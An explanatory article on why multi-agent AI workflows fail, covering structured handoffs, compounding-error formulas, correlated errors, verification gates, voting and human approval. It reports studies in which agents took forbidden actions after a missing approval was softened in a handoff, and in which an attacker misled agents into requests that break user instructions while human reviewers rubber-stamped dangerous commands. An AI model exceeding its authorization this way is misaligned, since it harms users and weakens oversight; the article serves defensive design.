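The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) recommends that agents hand over work in fixed fields instead of free text. For example, an agent handling an insurance claim would pass on the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and list of documents. Software can then check that nothing is missing. But the customer record in the discount workflow also had fixed fields, and the status went wrong there most often. The fields need to allow for the true status, including that nobody has decided yet.

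Suppose a salesperson at the invented firm asks the sales agent to arrange a 15% discount for a customer, and the sales agent passes the request to the finance agent. The message could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact | The customer wants 15% off its renewal, and the sales manager is inclined to agree |
| Source | Recording of the sales call on November 24, 2026, with a link |
| Decision status | Not approved and not yet submitted. Do not quote more than 10% off until the pricing manager approves an exception |
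| Open questions | Would the customer accept 10% with a longer contract? |
| Requester's permissions | The salesperson may see this customer's prices and contract, but not profit margins |

The link lets the finance agent check the original instead of relying on the summary, and the open question helps keep it from treating an uncertain point as settled. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems (2026)* points out that a handoff passes on responsibility along with information, so the recipient needs to know how uncertain a result is before acting on it. Software should fill in the permissions, as it did in the delegation repair.

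The decision status needs the most care. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs in which an earlier agent had correctly found that an approval was missing. In one example, the missing security review was still mentioned in the handoff but described as a formality, and the next agent tried to send the document. Across 64 handoffs, each run twice, the next agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs.

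The researchers then added four things to the same handoffs: an instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it, and what the agent could do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell to zero, but their rate was 7.0% when the researchers left out only the instruction to stop. This is why the status in the example includes "Do not quote more than 10% off" and names the pricing manager.

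The experiment probably exaggerates how much the wording matters, because the next agent had instructions to obey explicit blocks and treat caveats as optional. Telling it to check for authorization reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, even with the damaged handoffs. But those handoffs would still mislead any later agent without that instruction, so Sun and colleagues recommend repairing the message as well.

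A template can preserve only what the writer already knows. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), chains of eight agents played small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. After eight turns, the chains did about as well as a single agent that had played four times and remembered everything.

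On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, the chain of notes scored 1.65 out of 5. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open didn't help (1.57). When the writer of each note could read the full record of earlier games, the score rose to 3.47, even though the notes didn't get longer. Most of the loss therefore came from writing summaries of summaries. An agent that summarizes a long negotiation should work from the original calls and emails, within its access rights, rather than update the last summary.

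### Evidence from hospitals

Doctors face a similar problem when they hand over patients at the end of a shift. Many hospitals use a procedure called I-PASS, which covers the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of actions, what might go wrong, and a synthesis by the receiving doctor. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30% when Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS in nine training programs in the United States and Canada. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* describes the change as a package of measures. The list of topics may therefore not account for all of the improvement.

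Better messages don't always lead to measurably better results. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handoffs. Eight of nine quality measures had improved after 18 months, but readmissions hadn't changed significantly. The wider evidence on surgical handoffs is weak. Of the 41 studies in the review *Daily handover in surgery*, 92.7% compared results before and after a change, which makes it hard to rule out other causes.

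PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017) summarizes research in which standard handoff procedures improved the information passed on and patients' outcomes. The procedures could also take longer, and people still left things out. An electronic form can help with omissions. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a study by Clarke and colleagues in which such a form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

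For agents, the extra time matters less, and software can reject a message with an empty field. That check doesn't show whether the recipient has understood the message, which the last step of I-PASS is meant to confirm. The invented firm could copy that step by having the finance agent state the discount, its approval status and the next permitted action before acting. Software would compare the statement with the source of record and stop the work if they differed. If the finance agent replied "15%, approved", the firm would find the mistake before the customer received a quote.

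## Calculating how errors compound

Checks like the finance agent's restatement matter more in a long workflow than in a short one, because each step is another chance to go wrong. People often estimate the total risk with a simple formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n steps succeed is

success = pⁿ

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
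|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the chance of a perfect run falls to s, which is ln(s) / ln(p). For a 50% chance, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer task. By the same formula, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.7% per step to get all 20 steps right 95% of the time.

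The success rate and the number of steps have to refer to the same kind of step. The erratic sales agent gets 80% of its quotes right. If a quote takes five tool calls, the agent gets about 96% of calls right. A firm that mistakenly used 80% for each call would predict that only a third of the quotes are right.

Published papers often use the formula only as an illustration. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, calculates that an agent making four tool calls at 90% accuracy would succeed about 66% of the time. In the paper's experiment, tool-using agents got only 15% to 25% of code-analysis tasks right, but Narasimhan didn't measure their accuracy per call, so the results don't test the calculation.

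The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that any error spoils the final result, and that nobody fixes errors along the way. Real workflows break all these assumptions. Some violations make the true success rate higher than pⁿ, and others make it lower.

### When somebody catches the error

Let e be the error rate per step and c the fraction of errors that someone, or some later check, catches and fixes. An error then survives with probability e(1 − c), and the formula becomes

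success = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With e = 5% and c = 80%, 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Catching four errors in five raises the success rate as much as switching to an agent that makes a fifth as many. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives the same formula for a coordinating agent that checks the work of several others. It assumes that the coordinator catches the same share of errors in every subtask, which is optimistic if some subtasks are harder to check.

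Harmless errors affect the success rate the same way caught ones do. If half of an agent's errors are ones nobody downstream relies on, such as a misspelled internal note, the 20-step success rate is 60% even without checks.

A check can also spoil correct work. If it wrongly "fixes" a fraction f of the correct results, the success rate per step is

(1 − e)(1 − f) + ec

With f = 2%, the 20-step success rate falls from 82% to 56%. Above about 4%, the workflow would do better without the check.

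c therefore needs measuring. In the simulated discount workflow, later steps caught 60 of 96 status errors, so c was about 63%. An agent that only rereads its own work may do much worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve accuracy and can reduce it. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the most accurate of the three models corrected 16.7%, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a higher c. At these correction rates, 20 steps would succeed 43% to 47% of the time, though newer models may well correct more of their errors.

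### When errors have a common cause

Suppose the invented firm has five agents, each wrong 5% of the time. Their errors could be independent, or all five could rely on one page that is wrong 5% of the time. In an intermediate case, the page might be wrong 3% of the time, with each agent's own errors bringing its total to 5%.

| | Independent errors | Some shared, some independent | All from one page |
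|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong agents | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 22.6% | 12.6% | 5% |
| Chance that most are wrong | 0.1% | 3% | 5% |
| Chance that all five are wrong | 1 in 3.2 million | 3% | 5% |

A firm that assumes failures are independent will overestimate the chance of at least one failure and greatly underestimate the chance that everything fails. It will also put too much trust in majority votes, because five agents that read the same wrong page will agree on the wrong answer.

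In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of shared and isolated errors. They gave teams of agents questions that required facts from several documents, and planted false information either in the input that all the agents shared or in one agent's input. They tested three Qwen models in six kinds of workflow. On average, the shared error cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, and the isolated error cut it by about 2 to 4. In one workflow with densely connected agents, a shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8%.

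Agents are especially likely to follow a shared mistake if they have nothing to compare it with. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), every model followed an outdated note when no other note contradicted it. Two of the models could solve about 85% of the tasks but got only about 10% right with the note. All the models were small, but the larger ones resisted the outdated note when they also had a correct one.

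Using several different models doesn't make their errors independent if all the models receive the same bad input. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) gave eight AI models damaged records to repair. When each model received a different version of the damage, the average failure rate was 59.2%, and all eight failed on 4.6% of the records. When they all received the same version, the average was nearly unchanged at 59.9%, but all eight failed on 7.0% of the records. The study didn't meet its own criteria for a confirmed result, so this increase is only suggestive. Even 4.6% is about three times the rate expected if the errors were independent.

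Some records were probably just harder than others. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (2026), Zinner compared many models' answers to the same questions and found that most of their shared failures disappeared after an adjustment for question difficulty. The models that failed together mostly came from different developers. Buying models from several vendors may do less than a firm would expect to prevent the "monoculture collapse" that Reid and colleagues warn of, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

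### Easy and hard tasks

Differences in difficulty also change how success falls as workflows get longer. Suppose half of the firm's workflows are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 91%. The average is 95%, so pⁿ predicts that 36% of 20-step runs will succeed. But 82% of the easy runs and 15% of the hard runs would succeed, for an average of 48%. An agent that has already got ten steps right is probably working on an easy workflow, so its next step is more likely to succeed than the average step.

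The research organization METR tests agents on tasks of different lengths, measuring length by how long a task takes a person. From the results, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work. If so, the success rate follows pⁿ, with each minute as a step, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour ones.

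Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the failure rate fell over the course of a task for every model. Hamilton's version of the formula is

success = 0.5^((t/T)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A constant failure rate corresponds to k = 1, but the agents had a k of about 0.6. If T is one hour, an agent with k = 0.6 completes 35% of two-hour tasks and 84% of six-minute tasks, compared with 25% and 93% at a constant failure rate. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, as Ord had already pointed out in 2025.

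METR's results can't show how long a task can be if an agent has to succeed 99% of the time. A curve that fits them slightly better than Hamilton's curve gives a length 20 times as great. A firm that needs 99% reliability should test for it directly on its own short tasks rather than estimate it from the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

### One wrong page, 274 decisions

The formulas so far give the chance of a failure but not how far it spreads. *Fan-out* is the number of later decisions that use one result. In the invented firm, the old wiki page with the 20% discount limit has a large fan-out. Suppose the page stays up for 20 working days, every quote gives the full 20%, and one customer in four accepts. Suppose also that the finance agent writes a sales forecast every week and one quoted customer in ten asks the support agent about the price.

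| Decision that uses the wrong discount | Number in 20 working days |
|---|---|
| Quotes from the sales agent | 200 |
| Invoices from the finance agent | 50 |
| Weekly sales forecasts | 4 |
| Replies from the support agent | 20 |
| Total | 274 |

A mistake in a single quote would affect at most seven decisions: the quote, one invoice, one reply and four forecasts. It would cost the firm at most $1,000, while the single mistake on the page costs $50,000 in unnecessary discounts.

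The average number of errors doesn't show this difference. If each of the 200 quotes has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the firm can expect about ten wrong quotes a month, and rarely more than 16. If instead there is a 5% chance each month that the page is wrong, the average is also ten, but 19 months out of 20 have no wrong quotes and the other has 200. A firm that set aside money for ten wrong quotes a month would be badly short in that month.

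### Following an error through a network

Fan-out counts the decisions that an error can reach, but an agent may correct part of the error before passing it on, or make it worse. Yu and colleagues developed a method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), to estimate what happens on the way. It works in four stages:

1. The tester runs the same task twice, once as normal and once with a planted error.
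2. A language model compares the two versions of every agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error: false facts, invented content, departures from the source, and irrelevance.
3. From about 100 such pairs, the software estimates how strongly a change in one agent's output affects the next agent's input, and how strongly a change in an agent's input affects its output. An agent with a factor below 1 shrinks an incoming error, and one with a factor above 1 enlarges it.
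4. To predict the effect on the final result, the software multiplies the factors along each path and adds up the paths.

In a small network with only one kind of error, it is easy to calculate by hand how the error compounds. Suppose a wrong discount in a customer record changes the sales agent's input by 0.5. The sales agent has a factor of 0.8, so its output changes by 0.4. That output goes to the finance agent, which has a factor of 0.5, and to the support agent, which has a factor of 1.2. A fourth agent combines their outputs in a report for managers, carrying over 0.6 of any change in finance's output and 0.5 of any change in support's.

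| Path | Calculation | Change in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, finance, report | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Sales, support, report | 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.2 × 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Total | | 0.36 |

Two-thirds of the effect comes through the support agent. Halving that agent's factor reduces the change in the report to 0.24, while halving the finance agent's factor reduces it only to 0.30. Halving the sales agent's factor reduces it most, to 0.18, because both paths run through that agent.

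The full method uses a grid of factors for each agent instead of a single number, because one kind of error can turn into another. For instance, a false fact in a source could lead an agent to invent an explanation for it. If agents send work back and forth, REPA treats each round as a separate step.

The factors in REPA can't be negative, so two errors never cancel out. Its effects are also proportional, so it poorly describes a check with a threshold. For example, a tool that rejects every discount above 10% stops a 20% discount completely but lets a mistaken 9% discount through unchanged.

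Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on questions they hadn't used to estimate the factors. The predicted effects had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, where 1 means both are in the same order. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted error without following the paths, had a rank correlation of 0.47. REPA had a much smaller advantage in predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Its rank correlation varied between subjects, from 0.50 to 0.93.

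A firm could therefore use REPA to decide which agents to work on first. In another test, the researchers disabled parts of a team, used each method to choose one agent, and restored that agent's original instructions. REPA's choices raised accuracy from 17% to about 31%, close to the intact team's 32%.

The scores measure how much the content changes, so a change of 0.36 in the report doesn't mean that managers have a 36% chance of making a wrong decision. A single wrong digit can reverse a decision, even though much of a report can change without affecting it. Estimating how often the firm will make a bad decision still requires checking the decisions themselves.

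### Repeated edits to the same document

Errors accumulate when agents repeatedly edit a document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work. Each task came with a second task that undid it, so a perfect model would return the original document. For example, a model had to split a nonprofit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. The researchers ran ten round trips, or 20 edits, and measured how much of the content survived. They started a new session for every edit, so damage could carry over only through the document.

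The last column here applies pⁿ to the first round trip, as if every later one did the same proportional damage.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | What pⁿ predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |

All five models beat the formula's predictions by 7 to 25 points. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test can't reliably rank models for long tasks.

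These scores are shares of content rather than success rates, so they test pⁿ only loosely. A closer test is to count the runs with a serious failure, which Laban and colleagues define as a loss of at least ten points in one round trip. GPT 5.4 had a serious failure in the first round trip of 13.9% of runs. If that rate had stayed constant, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 55% did. The failure rate fell as the runs went on, as it did in Hamilton's analysis, and a likely reason is again that the tasks varied in difficulty. Most models returned Python code almost perfectly but damaged many other kinds of document.

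Serious failures caused about 80% of the total loss. A reviewer who looks at two or three edits will therefore often find nothing wrong, even in a workflow that ends badly. Small disadvantages also grew with the number of edits. Removing irrelevant documents from GPT 5.4's context raised its score by 0.4 points after two edits, but by 6.3 points after 20.

*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, from the researchers' employer, Microsoft, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little checking between steps, and says that checks and specialized tools can reduce the damage in real products. In the formula, the test's c was close to zero. Giving the models basic tools for editing files and running code didn't help, though. GPT 5.4's final score was 71.5% without the tools and 68.3% with them. The newest models in the test date from March 2026.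 OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, so current models probably lose less.

### Agents that see their own mistakes

The formula can also be too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without an error. The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

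Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because the context was longer. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this second effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Larger models were no less prone to it.

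Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show self-conditioning. They also completed far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning couldn't complete four. Most leading agents now use reasoning models, so self-conditioning is mainly a concern for firms that turn reasoning off or choose a cheaper model to save money. Such a firm could correct the error and start a new session without the wrong answers in its context.

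The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written counter and raise it by one every turn. The counter stayed correct where the running total had failed, presumably because adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total. A firm can make the agent's step easier by having software do the arithmetic.

### How the structure of a team changes the result

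The same formula applies when agents work in parallel. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents with different subtasks can't make up for each other's errors, so every part has to be right. If five agents each write one part of a contract and get it right 95% of the time, the whole contract is right 77% of the time.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their results without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator checks the other agents' work. In a decentralized team, the agents debate each other, and a hybrid team does both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of team, model and benchmark, and gave every arrangement the same total computation.

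| Arrangement | Average success rate | Error amplification in the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on an analysis of the text in the traces. It doesn't mean that teams failed on 17 times as many tasks. The single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that always failed would have less than twice as many failures. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates give a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and close to 1 for the others. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams, such as their efficiency, error amplification didn't significantly predict success.

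The kind of task mattered far more than the average differences between teams. On financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions in parallel, a centralized team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a centralized team lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, and an independent team lowered it to 17.0%. In one of these tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The team gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although neither job needed its own agent. The models were all from 2025 or earlier, but teams using better models could also divide work unnecessarily.

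A coordinator can stop errors or spread them, because everything passes through it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the coordinator reduced logical contradictions and omissions by comparing the other agents' results. In the simulations and experiments of *From Spark to Fire* (2026), however, errors spread quickly through teams with a central agent and more slowly through decentralized ones. The two findings are compatible because the effect depends on whether the coordinator checks the work. If it does, it raises c for the whole team, but if it only passes results on, its own mistakes become a common cause.

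### When to rely on pⁿ

The simple formula is a fair guide for a workflow of similar steps that draw on different sources, where every result matters and nobody checks the work in between. It also gives a useful first rough estimate. For 50 unchecked steps at 95% each, it puts the chance of getting every step right at about 8%, which is low enough to show a problem without a better model.

The formula is usually too pessimistic about long workflows that have working checks or mix easy and hard cases, and too optimistic when later steps are harder or an agent's mistakes lead to more mistakes. When many steps depend on one source, the formula is the wrong tool because the firm needs to know how many results would be wrong together.

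The invented firm can test the formula on its own work by running a complete 20-step workflow 20 times, with a different request each time. At 95% per step, pⁿ predicts about seven successes. If 16 runs succeed, the steps are probably catching most of each other's errors, and the recovery formula gives a c of about 78%. Twenty runs are too few to distinguish a 36% success rate from a 45% one, but that difference would rarely change whether the firm should use the agent.

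These runs all read the same wiki page, so they can't show what happens when the page is wrong. To find out, the firm should change the discount limit in a test copy of the page, repeat the runs and count how many results change.

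## Deciding where to check the work

Changing the page in a test copy shows which results depend on it, but the firm still has to decide where to check the work. A single check at the end of the workflow would cover every earlier step, but an error may be much harder to find by then.

### From false figure to approved conclusion

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a workflow of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher takes figures from a company's official filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text. In one of their examples, a false figure for the aircraft maker Boeing's cost of sales passes through all four:

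1. The researcher gives the cost as $71.2 billion. The correct figure is $63.1 billion, and anyone with the filing can see the difference.
2. The analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. The filing doesn't contain this number, so a checker has to look up both years and repeat the calculation.
3. The writer reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" because of supply chain disruptions. The error now comes with a plausible explanation.
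4. The reviewer, who has no filing to compare it with, approves the report as sound.

If costs rose 8.3% to $71.2 billion, they were about $65.7 billion the year before. With the correct figure, costs fell by about 4%, so the report explains an increase that did not happen.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher's answers to 140 questions, then tried to find them after each step. They had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims without any sources, and separately used a simple program to compare the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

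| Text after | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop came at the first handoff, where figures became calculations. The last handoff had little effect because the reviewer changed little. Part of the decline may be harmless, because later agents sometimes leave a figure out, and no method can find a figure that is no longer there.

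### A check at the end or at every handoff

In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar ran all four agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared using no check, one check after the last agent, and a gate at each of the three handoffs. The final check and the gates used the same kind of number-matching program. When a gate found a wrong number, it added a note telling the next agent to use the correct one.

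| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The comparison is unfair to the check at the end. That check could flag an error, but no agent came after it to make the correction, so it could not lower the survival rate. A real firm would send a flagged report back. The difference of 2.3 points is presumably variation between runs. The first experiment is better evidence for checking early, because there the program found 91.9% of the false figures at the start and 67.1% at the end.

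The gates could also compare figures with the correct values, which a firm has only for facts in a source of record. Without those values, a checker has to judge whether a number looks plausible. When Singh and Pawar had four other models try this on the researcher's text, the models found between 51.4% and 87.0% of the false figures. They did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, since a cost figure that is 15% too high can easily look plausible for a large company. The study used only older models, and current ones probably notice more, but no reader can tell from the text alone that a plausible figure is false.

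The lower quality score is less worrying than it looks. It measures only whether a report is consistent, so a fluent report built on a false figure can score well. Much of the drop came from missing figures, because in 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught, the next agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one. Software that inserts the correct figure itself would avoid this. Some of the drop may also be chance, since reports checked at the end scored 0.28 points higher than unchecked ones even though that check couldn't change them.

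### Gates that catch the same errors

Singh and Pawar predict survival by multiplying the three gates' miss rates:

24.6% × 48.3% × 89.3% = 10.6%

If the independence assumption behind pⁿ held here, the three gates together would have caught about 89% of the false figures. They caught 76.9%. The first gate alone caught 75.4%, or 261 figures, and the other two added only five. All three used the same method, so a number that got past the first gate because of its format, such as "71.2B" instead of "$71.2 billion", was likely to get past the others too.

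The second gate may still have been useful. The first gate flagged most of the false figures, but 70.2% were still in the analyst's text. After the second gate, only 24.6% were in the writer's text. Without gates, the share fell only from 92.2% to 65.9% at the same step. The second gate probably helped by repeating corrections that the analyst had ignored. A firm might get the same benefit from one early gate that stops the work until the number is right, instead of several advisory gates.

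### Five kinds of check

| Kind of check | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Limits, totals and required fields | Covers only what someone thought to write down |
| Comparison with the source | Prices, dates and decisions that have a source of record | Passes any error that is in the source itself |
| Second model | Whether a summary matches a call or a contract | Often makes the same mistakes as the first model |
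| Vote among several runs | Erratic errors on tasks with one right answer | Confirms a mistake that most runs share |
| Person | Exceptions, and decisions that need someone's authority | Pays less attention as requests pile up |

Fixed rules should come first wherever they apply, because they take almost no resources per use and work as well on the thousandth case as on the first. In the simulated customer service department, a cap inside the payment tool stopped every overpayment in 20 runs. But only a comparison with the customer's record would catch a mistaken discount within the cap.

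A second model is most useful when it receives the original document along with the work it is checking. Without the document, it can only judge whether the work seems plausible, like GPT-4o in the first experiment.

### What voting adds

In the earlier example of five agents with a 5% error rate, the majority is wrong only 0.116% of the time if errors are independent. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use this calculation to design a system for companies. The system splits a task into small actions, has several models carry out each one, groups the answers by meaning and picks one from the largest group. When a vote is close, it adds voters, up to 13. The researchers, who work for the agent software company Lyzr, report 3.4 errors per million actions.

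Their own theory doesn't support a figure that low. They report a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of different model families, where 0 means independent and 1 means that the models always fail together. For correlated errors, they give this upper limit:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × error rate if independent + ρ × p

Here ρ is the correlation and p is the error rate of one agent. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the limit is about 0.5% for five voters and 0.4% (4,000 errors per million) for 13. Extra voters shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. Patel and colleagues also calculate that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but the same formula then allows an error rate of almost 5%, about the same as a single agent's. They acknowledge that voting can't correct errors that all the agents share.

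Other researchers have found much higher correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

which gives about 2.2 for the nine models. However many similar models joined the panel, it would never be worth more than 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Some of these items are debatable even among people, so the correlation may be lower on tasks with clear answers.

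The problem remains even when tasks have clear answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models problems with answers that software could check. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems (only 17 problems) and 7.9% of the programming tasks, so a vote among them could not have produced the right answer in those cases.

When two models both get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

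Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. If two checkers each accept a share p of false claims, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time (p = 10%) and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, which would raise that 1% to 4.2% and 3.3%. These correlations come from the models' internal activity, not their written answers. In the test, 9.8% of false claims got past two models of the same family and 8.9% got past two of different families. With another way of reading the models, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. A firm should therefore choose the more accurate checker,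 whichever company makes it.

Of the invented firm's two sales agents, voting would therefore help only the erratic one.

### Approving without looking

A person might be a more independent check than another model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which already relied mainly on human evaluation.

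People often approve requests without examining them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. But in an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, once in each session, replaced a normal request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

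Adding the testers to the automated check would have helped very little. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%. Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. People responsible for real customers may be more careful, but they will also see many more than 50 requests.

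Reviewers can miss many defects even when they look, and their confidence is no better a guide to correctness than the agent's own. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. In 71 cases, the agent's code passed the visible tests but contained a hidden defect, and the participants fixed only 28 of them. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

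Their alertness also faded quickly. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between.

Too many requests for approval can lead people to turn the check off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that mishandled files. Human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run without asking. Software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they had given up reading agents' logs because of time pressure, fatigue and too much information. People may also approve requests out of habit, so a long record of approvals doesn't necessarily show that they trust the agent.

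### Making human review work

The most useful change is for agents to ask for approval less often, and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans may need changing more often, but people can also judge them more easily.

A request for approval should state what will happen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people made 960 approval decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. An attacker had misled the agent in these scenarios, but a reviewer needs the same information when the agent makes a mistake on its own.

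| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing the rule and the history. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. The fullest version takes 17 seconds longer than the short description, which costs about 28 cents at $60 an hour.

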